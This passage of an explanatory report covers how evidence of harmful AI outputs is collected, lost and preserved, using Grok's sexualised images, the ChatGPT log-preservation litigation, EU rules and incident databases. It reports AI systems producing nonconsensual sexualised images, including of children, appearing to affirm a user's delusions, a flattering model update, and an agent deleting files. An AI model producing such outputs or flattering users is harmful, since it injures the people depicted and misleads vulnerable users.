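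| Copyleaks, in Indicator | Nonconsensual sexualised images in the stream it observed | 31 December | About one a minute |

Copyleaks called its estimate of one image a minute conservative. It counted only images that it judged nonconsensual in the stream it was watching, so quoting the figure as Grok's overall rate could understate that rate by a factor of a hundred.

Some samples can't be used to estimate how common a failure is. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned images of women. This helps show whom abusive users targeted. But the researchers selected the requests because they were abusive, so the sample can't show what share of all requests were abusive.

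Even a fair sample can consist of incomplete records. CCDH did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not estimate how many images altered a real photograph without the person's consent. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. This suggests that people often used Grok on strangers' pictures, but the figures cover every kind of request, while about a quarter or more of the mentions asked for an image.

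### What late collection does

Bouchaud reported that most of the content was still online on 2 January. On 15 January, only 29 of the 101 images of children that CCDH had identified were still accessible in posts, according to *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026), an article in the Scottish magazine Holyrood.

Suppose X had removed images of children at this rate and left everything else up. A researcher who drew a new random sample of 20,000 on 15 January would expect to find 29 images of children and estimate a total of about 6,700. The true figure would be three and a half times as high. The usual margin of error would not account for the missing images, because it covers only chance.

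| Sample | Images of children expected or found | Estimated total | 95% range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH's 20,000 | 101 | 23,300 | 18,800 to 27,900 |
| 20,000 drawn on 15 January | 29 | 6,700 | 4,300 to 9,100 |
| 525,000 drawn on 15 January | 761 | 6,700 | 6,200 to 7,200 |

The last row shows why a bigger sample doesn't help. It produces a narrower range around the same wrong number.

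The size of the bias depends on how much more often the company removes harmful outputs than others. If p is the true share of harmful images, s the chance that a harmful image is still up, and r the same chance for any other image, then:

**share of harmful images in a late sample = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × r)**

If the company removed both kinds at the same rate, s and r would be equal and a late sample would still give the right share. If only 29% of Grok's sexualised images had survived, but all its other images had, a late sample would have put the sexualised share at about 35% instead of 65%. X probably removed images of adults in swimwear less often than images of children, so the real effect on the share may have been smaller.

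A researcher can correct for removals if someone collected a small batch early and later checked how much of it remained. In CCDH's sample, 29% of the images of children had survived, so someone who estimated 6,700 on 15 January could divide by that rate to estimate an original total of about 23,300. The correction is rough because a survival rate measured on 101 images could be off by nine percentage points, which alone would put the corrected total between about 17,900 and 33,700.

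CCDH's own estimate may be low for the same reason, since its sample could be missing images that X had already removed.

According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH found that images stayed available at their own web addresses after X had taken down the posts. A researcher who had saved those addresses could have checked the files later, even though a search of X for the posts would have found nothing. However, the law severely limits what a researcher may open or keep when the images are of children.

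Removals can also make a system appear to improve. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated Bouchaud's measurement and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The group took this as a sign that X had added safeguards. Faster removal could have produced a similar fall, so researchers should collect the second sample as long after posting as they did the first. Conger and colleagues separately found that Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis after X's mid-January announcement, which supports the group's explanation.

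### Collecting before the scandal

The surest way to avoid collecting data too late is to start before anyone knows it will matter. The New York Times could report a 14-fold increase in Grok's images only because Tweet Binder's data also covered the nine quiet days before the surge, which nobody had a reason to study at the time.

A university could keep such a record itself by copying a fixed fraction of Grok's replies as they appear. The simplest fair method uses the ID number that X gives each post. Software computes a hash of the ID and keeps the post if the hash, treated as an integer, is divisible by, say, 231. This selects about one post in 231, and neither the post's content nor the researcher's opinions can affect the choice. If the university publishes the rule in advance, others can check later that the university followed it.

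For Grok's images, the rule would have collected about 150 a day before the surge and 2,100 a day during it, or roughly 20,000 over CCDH's 11 days. Researchers could also have estimated the total without help from X or a data company by multiplying the number of posts collected by 231. With 20,000 posts, the error in that estimate would be about 1.4%.

The software should save the question along with the reply, then check each post again after an hour, a day and a week. These checks would show how quickly X removes different kinds of output. The software would still miss anything X deleted before the first copy. It should also log its own breakdowns so that researchers don't mistake a gap in the data for a period without posts.

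This method's main weakness is that it requires reliable access to every new reply, which X controls. X's commercial Pro API costs $5,000 a month (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). Researchers who collect posts without the API may be sued. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over data it had gathered for a study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but according to Conger and colleagues, an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Buying data from an analytics company avoids some of these problems, but then outsiders have to trust the supplier's counts.

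Continuous collection works for Grok because it answers in public. With search summaries and most chatbots, researchers can regularly ask their own questions and record the answers, as the Internet Archive has begun to do. However, these records don't show how often users received harmful answers.

### What platform APIs leave out

Some platforms offer researchers a special API free of charge, but data from a company's own systems can still be incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri found large gaps in two of these APIs, Meta's Content Library and TikTok's Research API.

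Researchers set up automated accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. The accounts scrolled through Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed while software recorded every post the platforms sent. The researchers then requested exactly those posts through the official tools.

Meta's tool covers only accounts with enough followers, which excluded 49% of the Instagram posts the test accounts had seen. Both tools take up to four days to add new posts, so they never include Stories and live streams, which disappear within 24 hours. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often for breaking the platform's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Some of the posts had millions of views before they became unavailable.

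The tools also leave out information about the posts they do include. TikTok's web page receives 186 data fields, but its research API provides only 32. Many of the missing fields concern TikTok's own decisions, such as whether it reduced a post's reach or labelled it as AI-generated. Meta limits researchers to 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments under a few viral posts could use up the whole allowance.

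The researchers call the result survivorship bias, because the posts that a platform removes are the least likely to be in its research data. If X offered a similar API with a four-day delay, a researcher using it would never get a Grok image that X deleted on the third day. Researchers could discover such a gap by comparing the API's data with posts they had collected themselves, as Bekavac and Palmieri did, so an API can't fully replace independent collection.

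### Access to public data under EU law

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data for studying systemic risks in the EU. These risks include the spread of illegal content, so the article should cover sexualised images of children on X. The New York Times might not qualify, because researchers must be independent of commercial interests.

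X was turning researchers away well before the Grok images appeared. In June 2025, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked for data to help it detect accounts that promote "nudify" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people. X replied that the application failed to show a connection with the risks named in the law, Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X*. Other researchers had received exactly the same text. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and got no answer. Apple and Google provided data from their app stores with little trouble, while Meta required the group to accept burdensome rules.

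On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision under the Act that a company had broken the rules. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists deceptive blue checkmarks and an inadequate database of advertisements among the violations. The third was obstructing researchers, which accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to Bekavac and Palmieri. They write that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and used its terms of service to forbid them from collecting data on their own.

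The decision came too late to help with the Grok images, which began to flood X less than four weeks later. According to the law journal eucrim, X had 90 working days just to submit a plan for fixing the problems.

The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that X will screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge, and stop using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping, or automatically copying, public posts. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission then clarified several points that X has to consider.

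The promise on scraping may be the most useful part of the plan, because researchers could then collect Grok's replies before X removes them. But Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X would only stop forbidding scraping in its contract with researchers. They would not gain a right to scrape, and X could still block their software. The plan also promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining the term, and the law doesn't define "publicly accessible". Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare X's research data with what users see on the site. An audit that checked only for an application form and a fee waiver could approve an API that contains none of the deleted posts.

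Musk is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. If the challenge succeeds, X may have less reason to keep its promises to researchers, depending on which parts of the decision the court rejects.

### Private chats: donated logs and data requests

None of these methods capture private chats, where some of the worst outputs may be. AI Forensics reports that Grok's website and app could produce images far more explicit than those from its public account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. X's January restrictions did not apply to the website or app. The CCDH and New York Times estimates, which run into the millions, include only images that Grok posted publicly.

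Researchers can ask users to donate their chat logs. Many services let users export their history, and EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. A request under that law may produce information that the export leaves out, such as records of account activity. Neither the export nor the request is likely to provide the hidden instructions or exact settings behind an answer.

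People who choose to donate may differ from other users, which causes the same kind of bias as late collection. The formula above still applies if p is the share of users who have had a harmful chat, s the chance that such a user donates, and r the chance that any other user does. Suppose 1% of users have had a harmful chat and they are five times as likely to donate as other users. About 4.8% of the donated logs would then come from them, nearly five times their true share. Donated logs can also underrepresent these users if they are too ashamed of what they wrote to share it.

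A call for users to donate their chat logs after a scandal will mostly attract people who think the scandal affected them. Their logs can show in detail how a harmful conversation developed, but not how common such conversations are. To estimate that, a researcher would do better to recruit a random group of users in advance and collect everyone's logs on the same schedule. WildChat's users didn't pick which chats to share, but they knew that researchers would keep the logs, and they may not have been typical users.

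An export contains only the chats still in the account, so deletions are a problem here too. Monthly exports would reduce these losses but miss any chat started and deleted between two exports. Donors may also want to remove chats about their health or other people. The researcher can allow this but should ask donors to record how many chats they removed and roughly why, so that the gaps are visible.

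Donors could also edit an exported file before handing it over. A researcher who can't watch every donor request the file can ask for a second export a week later and check that the old messages have the same words and times in both files.

With hundreds of donors, the researcher can run these checks on a random sample of the logs. If 5% of the logs contained changes that the checks would reveal, checking 60 random logs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The researcher should choose which logs to check only after receiving them all, since a donor who knew their log wouldn't be checked could alter it without being caught.

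People who appear in an AI system's outputs can also make data requests, even if they never used the system. A picture of an identifiable person is personal data, so a woman in the EU whose photograph Grok altered could ask X for the images of her that it holds. If X had removed them from public view but kept copies, the request might recover evidence that no outside researcher could collect. She would probably have to supply links or account names to help X find the images, which is difficult if she never saw the posts before they disappeared.

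## What must companies keep, who may see it, and what may researchers hold?

When X takes down a Grok image, it may still have a copy, along with the prompt and the server log. A regulator or a court can order a company to keep such records, but the people who can then read them are mostly officials and the parties to a lawsuit. Researchers can copy an output while it is public, but some of the worst outputs are illegal to possess, and privacy law and contracts restrict what researchers may do with others.

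### The European Commission's order on Grok

On 8 January 2026, during the surge of sexualised images on X, the European Commission announced that X had to keep all internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026. According to GDN Online, a news site, this extended a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* dates the earlier order to January 2025, when the Commission was worried about political content on X before the German elections.

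The legal basis for the European Commission's order that X retain all documents relating to Grok is the EU's Digital Services Act, most likely Article 72. That article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission require a very large platform to retain all documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. The Commission can also demand access to the platform's databases and algorithms and appoint outside experts to help. It doesn't need to open a formal investigation first. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026) describes the order as preventive, and the Commission opened its investigation 18 days later.

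"All internal documents and data" is broad enough to include prompts, logs and deleted images. It is less clear whether the order covers private chats in Grok's own app and website, because the Commission addressed it to X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Her argument concerns X's duty to assess risks, but a similar one could apply to records.

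The order also came six months after Grok's antisemitic posts, so it can't recover anything X or xAI destroyed in the meantime. But the Commission had asked X about antisemitic output in November 2025, which gave the company a reason to keep what remained.

By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced an extension. Vergnolle still described the investigation's outcome as open on 3 December. If the order expires before the investigation ends, it will no longer require X to keep the records, though other legal duties may still apply. The Commission has already extended one order to X, so it may well do so again.

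### Who can read the Grok records?

The order leaves the material on X's own systems rather than moving it to a neutral archive, and outsiders cannot check that X has kept everything. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said officials needed to be able to access the material "if we request it explicitly", so the Commission may never see most of it.

Under Article 84, professional secrecy binds the Commission, national authorities, and any auditors and experts they use, so they can't freely pass on what they obtain. The company under investigation has better access to the Commission's file than the public does, because Article 79 lets it see the evidence before a final decision, with exceptions for confidential information and internal documents. For example, Meta may now examine the documents in the file on scam advertisements and reply to the findings, according to the European Commission's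 *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

A researcher could request documents under the EU's general law on public access, but an earlier case involving X suggests that this would be slow and probably unsuccessful. In September 2023, someone asked the European Commission for X's first risk assessment under the DSA, and the Commission refused. It argued to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that documents in a DSA investigation file are presumed confidential, as they are in competition cases. Under such a presumption, officials don't have to examine whether releasing a particular document would do harm.

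The Ombudswoman disagreed, because the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk assessments eventually. She recommended that the Commission review the report for release, and when it didn't, she upheld her finding of maladministration in May 2026 (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman regrets Commission’s handling of access request for X’s assessment* (2026)). X had published a version of the report in November 2024.

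Grok's internal logs would be harder to obtain than that report. The Ombudswoman argued mainly that the report was meant to become public, but prompts and server logs are not. The logs also contain users' personal data. Even the published reports would not have helped much, since Vergnolle found no mention of Grok as a risk in any of X's three annual reports.

The Commission can now use the same powers over ChatGPT. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has added the chatbot to the list of services subject to the DSA's strictest rules. An order about ChatGPT could preserve private conversations as well as public posts, and would raise the privacy problems a US court faced in 2025.

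### The court order to keep ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles. In January 2025, they asked the court to make OpenAI stop deleting conversations.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users expected deletion and that privacy laws around the world gave them a right to it. By May, the company still had not said whether it would keep such chats without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law required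 it to delete the data.

Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's API, which the company had normally kept for 30 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the publishers' request inappropriate and said it set a bad precedent. His objection has merit because millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit had been told they could delete their conversations.

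The argument for keeping deleted chats is that people may delete the ones that matter most. District Judge Sidney Stein accepted this argument in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright. Suppose 1% of all chats reproduce an article, and users delete 30% of those but 10% of the others. About 0.78% of the remaining chats would then do so.

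OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, most of them little-known news sites.

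OpenAI may therefore still hold chats that users believe are gone. These could include chats from the last week of April 2025, when the overly flattering GPT-4o update was live, because a chat deleted then could still have been within its 30-day deletion period when the order arrived. Researchers studying the update have no right to request them.

### The 20 million conversations

OpenAI also had to give the publishers a sample of the logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted 20 million as a first step. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of customers on the Enterprise plan. It therefore doesn't include the chats that OpenAI set aside under the May 2025 order.

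OpenAI then resisted handing over the full sample, and Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she again rejected the company's privacy objection in December, because identifying details would be removed from the logs and a protective order would restrict their use. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026).

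OpenAI delivered the first version in December, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January, a week before the parties had to finish gathering evidence.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that the company kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The publishers say these replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up material on the web, and they expected to find many of their articles in those conversations.

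Other logs still exist but are hard to use. OpenAI normally keeps recent conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The publishers allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations after they sued. If a preservation order doesn't specify a usable format, an investigator could end up with a complete archive that is impractical to search.

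The publishers also dispute what OpenAI told the court about the burden of searching its logs. In May 2025, an OpenAI employee declared that the company had no way to search a large set of logs and would have to build one. According to the motion, he later testified that OpenAI had already assembled 78 million conversations, with personal details removed, to test internally how often its models repeated copyrighted text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over 88 million more logs.

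These are one side's accusations, and many of the supporting passages are blacked out in the public copy. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet, but Wang said at a hearing in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her order.

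The publishers have asked the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that complete logs would have shown ChatGPT reproducing their articles on a substantial scale. US courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. A researcher can't make the same assumption about Grok's deleted posts, because some of them may have been harmless.

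### Logs and serious incidents under the AI Act

Court orders come after something has gone wrong, whereas the EU's AI Act is meant to ensure that records of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, already exist. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the Act doesn't specify exactly what they must contain, so a company could comply without storing the full text of each output.

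Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. According to AI Investigations, a provider normally has 15 days to report an incident to the authorities, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities what it plans to do. After that, Article 73 no longer prevents the change, although the authorities can use other powers to stop it. The rule would still prevent a company from repairing a system first and reporting the incident later, when nobody could reproduce the failure.

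An AI agent that is deleting files has to be stopped quickly, but shutting it down can erase the working memory that an investigator needs. AI Investigations recommends starting with the least destructive step: revoking the agent's passwords and keys, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and only then shutting it down. According to the site, no standard exists for preserving an agent's state, and Article 73 doesn't specify a method.

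Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date AI Investigations gave in June. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the main high-risk rules, including those on logs, to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the postponement doesn't appear to cover it directly. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

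Even then, these rules would not cover most of the failures discussed so far. A general chatbot such as Grok is not normally a high-risk system unless somebody uses it for one of the listed purposes. The makers of the most powerful general models must separately document and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for such models have also agreed to report the chain of events and analyse the root cause. These reports go to the authorities, and the public has no general right to read them.

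### When a user has died

Families have sued chatbot companies over several deaths, and how much they could learn depended largely on whether they could open the user's account. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them in their lawsuit. That November, OpenAI responded in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* that the excerpts the family chose needed more context. OpenAI gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public could not compare the two versions.

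Megan Garcia had less access to her son's messages. Sewell Setzer died in 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see his last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets. The parties agreed to settle her lawsuit in January 2026. A settlement can spare a family a painful trial, but it also removes one of the few chances for chat logs to become public evidence.

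In another case, a ChatGPT user in Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to support his delusions about her. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had declined to give Adams's estate the full history of the chats. The videos contain only what the son chose to show, so they can't establish what else ChatGPT wrote.

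A US company must normally stop destroying relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even before a judge orders it to. A lawyer's letter that identifies the account and the dates makes it harder for the company to say later that it didn't know. The New York Times sent OpenAI such a letter in January 2024. A bereaved family can send one within days of a death, before a 30-day deletion period ends. A researcher with no legal claim can write too, but the letter would usually not create a duty to keep the records.

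### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also lose control of its records by going out of business. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Its chat logs had commercial value, and 42 state attorneys general objected to their sale, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

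In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own announcement, states that the buyer will receive user data along with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

That protects children from having their private conversations sold, but leaves open what happens to the conversations afterwards. The bankrupt company could hold them until the court decides, or somebody could eventually delete them, even though they are the records most likely to show how the service treated minors. Bankruptcy alone doesn't end a company's duty to preserve evidence for existing lawsuits. But that duty would not necessarily cover a child whose family has not yet sued, and a company that is closing has little money to maintain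 an archive for people who may never ask for it.

The problem with adults' chats is that the new owner can change the models and the retention rules, and may know little about how the old system worked. If a user in 2027 disputes a conversation from 2025, the text may have survived without the instructions and model version that would explain it. Users who want their own record can export or record their chats before the transfer.

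### Who benefits from these duties?

| Records | Minimum period | Main readers outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| X's documents and data on Grok | Until the end of 2026 | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
| Deleted ChatGPT conversations set aside in 2025 | Until the court or the parties end the duty | None, unless the court orders disclosure |
| Logs of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Six months, once the rules apply | Regulators, on request |
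| Material in a US platform's report of child abuse images | One year | NCMEC, the US clearing house, and the police |
| Records relevant to a US lawsuit | From when the company can expect the lawsuit until it ends | The parties, their experts and the court |

None of these duties was designed for independent researchers. Researchers can benefit indirectly if a regulator publishes its findings or a lawyer files a log as a public exhibit, but someone else chooses the extract, usually to prove a legal point. Logs made public in a copyright lawsuit, for example, will not be a fair sample of dangerous medical advice.

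The main exception is another part of the DSA, which lets researchers approved by a national regulator request non-public data from the largest platforms. These requests could in principle cover removed outputs. A researcher would still have to describe the data in advance, and the company can object on grounds of security or trade secrets.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two AI companies gave outside evaluators more access than any regulator is known to have. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

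OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's first results from Anthropic show how much redactions can matter. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how quickly the company's models were improving. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. Readers learned METR's conclusion and that important evidence was missing, but could not check the reasoning. The assessment is still better than a company's unsupported statement, since METR had seen the evidence and had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic's account.

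An embedded evaluator could settle disputes like those Google's AI Overviews caused in 2024. It could search the logs for the disputed answer and report whether the system had produced it, without releasing anyone's data. There is no public sign that either company has used evaluators in this way, and the work might fall outside the evaluators' agreed scope. The arrangements are voluntary, so a company could decline to renew them after an embarrassing report. They would be more useful for investigating deleted outputs if the evaluators could choose which incidents to examine and had to disclose every request the company refused.

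### Images that researchers may not keep

A researcher who can't get the company's copy of ordinary text can save their own, but this is not true of sexual images of children. Knowingly possessing them is a crime in the United States, with no general exception for research, and the law covers AI-made pictures that look real or that alter a photograph of an identifiable child. A narrow defence covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. A researcher who found the 101 images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample could not have relied on this defence.

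A study of Grok therefore can't preserve its most serious evidence in the usual way. A team should get legal advice and arrange a reporting route before it starts collecting, because software that automatically downloads every image may save illegal ones before anyone looks at them. The team can record the post's number, the time and the words of the request, then report the post's address to a hotline. Sharing text that identifies a victim can also be unlawful, so this record may need restricted storage too.

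Intimate images of adults fall under different rules. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Act doesn't require platforms to keep a copy for investigators. The Act doesn't criminalize private possession, and it has an exception for good-faith disclosure for legitimate scientific purposes.

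The 48-hour limit is right for victims, but researchers who visit once a week will miss much of what they want to count. Collecting soon after posting would fix the undercount, but the woman in the picture did not agree to a university keeping it, and a leak would harm her again. For most research questions, a coded description is enough, such as a note that Grok altered a real photograph at a stranger's request. The team could then delete the picture, unless the woman wants it kept as evidence for a complaint.

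### Exposed chats and terms of service

Privacy law also applies to text that anyone can open. The 110,000 ChatGPT conversations that a crawler found through share links may include names, illnesses and confessions. A university in the EU that downloads them becomes responsible for that personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The university needs a legal basis and safeguards, and must meet stricter conditions for information about health, religion or sexuality.

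The GDPR makes some exceptions for research. A university may not have to contact everyone in a dataset if that would take disproportionate effort, and it can sometimes refuse a deletion request if erasing the data would seriously impair the research. These exceptions don't permit it to publish the chats. A cautious team would keep the originals encrypted, work from a copy without names, and set a date for deciding what to destroy.

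Because removing names changes the text's hash, the team should first put the original messages in a hash tree. But a plain hash of a short message is not private. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a fast computer could hash them all in seconds or minutes and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number, called a salt, prevents this:

**published fingerprint = hash(random salt joined to the message)**

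The team keeps the salt secret and reveals it only with the message. If the salt has 128 random bits, nobody can in practice try every combination.

Contracts also limit researchers. X's terms of November 2024 forbid scraping without permission and set damages of $15,000 for every million posts viewed in a day beyond the first million. A study of 20,000 Grok images would be far below that threshold, but X could still close the researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. X has promised EU regulators that it will stop using its terms against eligible researchers, but that promise will not help a journalist in New York. Breaking a website's terms is not the same as breaking criminal law, though a university may refuse to take the risk.

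### Hashes without the content

A researcher can document an illegal image by keeping only its hash. For example, their software could hash a Grok image, report its address to a hotline and immediately discard the file. If X or the police still have the image, an authorised person can hash that copy later. A match would show that the researcher had encountered exactly that file, and a trusted timestamp on the hash would show that they had done so before X deleted it.

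The hash is useless if nobody has kept the image. It also can't show that the picture was illegal, or that Grok made it. An ordinary hash changes completely if X compresses the image again, so investigators also use perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. These can produce false matches, and they can identify only pictures that somebody has already examined and listed, which would not include a new image from Grok.

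The software must also receive the file to hash it, which could itself be unlawful in some places, so letting an authorised body open the address is safer. David Thiel of Stanford University used a version of this approach in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), which examined LAION-5B, a list of billions of web addresses that developers had used to train image generators. His team checked likely addresses with PhotoDNA, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped to confirm the results. The study found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008, and the researchers did not have to build a collection of abuse images.

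The same division of labour would work for Grok. Researchers could draw the random sample and send suspicious addresses to a hotline within the hour, and the hotline could return a count of confirmed images. This would correct one weakness of the published estimate, which relied on reviewers who were trying not to view illegal material. The work would need funding, because it would take time from analysts whose main job is to get images removed and help identify victims.

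### An evidence locker for AI outputs

Human rights investigators faced a similar problem years earlier, when platforms began automatically removing violent videos, some of which were evidence of war crimes. For *“Video Unavailable”* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content cited in its reports and found that 619, or 11%, were gone. It called for an independent mechanism to preserve such material. The Human Rights Center at Berkeley compared possible designs in *Digital Lockers* (2021). With this approach, often called an evidence locker, a platform removes content from public view but gives a copy to a trusted body, which lets approved investigators apply to see it.

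An AI version would need to store the full record of an output, including the instructions and settings that only the company holds. The deposit should happen automatically at the moment of removal, with a hash and a timestamp, so that the company cannot choose which records to submit. Changing a model or its instructions after an incident should also trigger a deposit.

A locker of private chats would be much harder to justify. A collection of the most disturbing chats would attract hackers, police and lawyers. People also objected strongly when the ChatGPT court order overrode deletion, even though it did so for only a few months. It would be sensible to start with public outputs and add a private chat only with the user's consent or under a specific legal order. Illegal images would have to stay with bodies already allowed to hold them.

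Investigators would also need to check whether the company was depositing everything. Researchers who continuously copy a random sample of Grok's public replies could help. They would note which of the copied posts X had removed, send the hashes of those posts to the locker and ask how many it held. If the locker held only 150 of 200, the researchers could estimate that about a quarter of all removed posts were missing, give or take six percentage points. They could make this comparison without seeing anything else in the locker, but the company would have to deposit each output exactly as published, or the hashes would not match.

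## What do AI incident databases preserve?

AI incident databases catalogue cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. They are the closest public equivalent to an evidence archive for AI outputs, which doesn't seem to exist yet. Someone who first hears of Grok's deleted posts in 2030 may well search these databases, where they will find plenty of news coverage but hardly any of the original evidence.

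### Reports and incidents

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* sorts 1,600 of the database's incidents by type of risk and harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules the database's editors have followed since 1 October.

A *report* in the database is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, with its own title, author, date, web address and text. An *incident* is the editors' summary of an event, usually about 500 characters long. If a second newspaper covers the event or a victim sues, editors add another report to the same incident.

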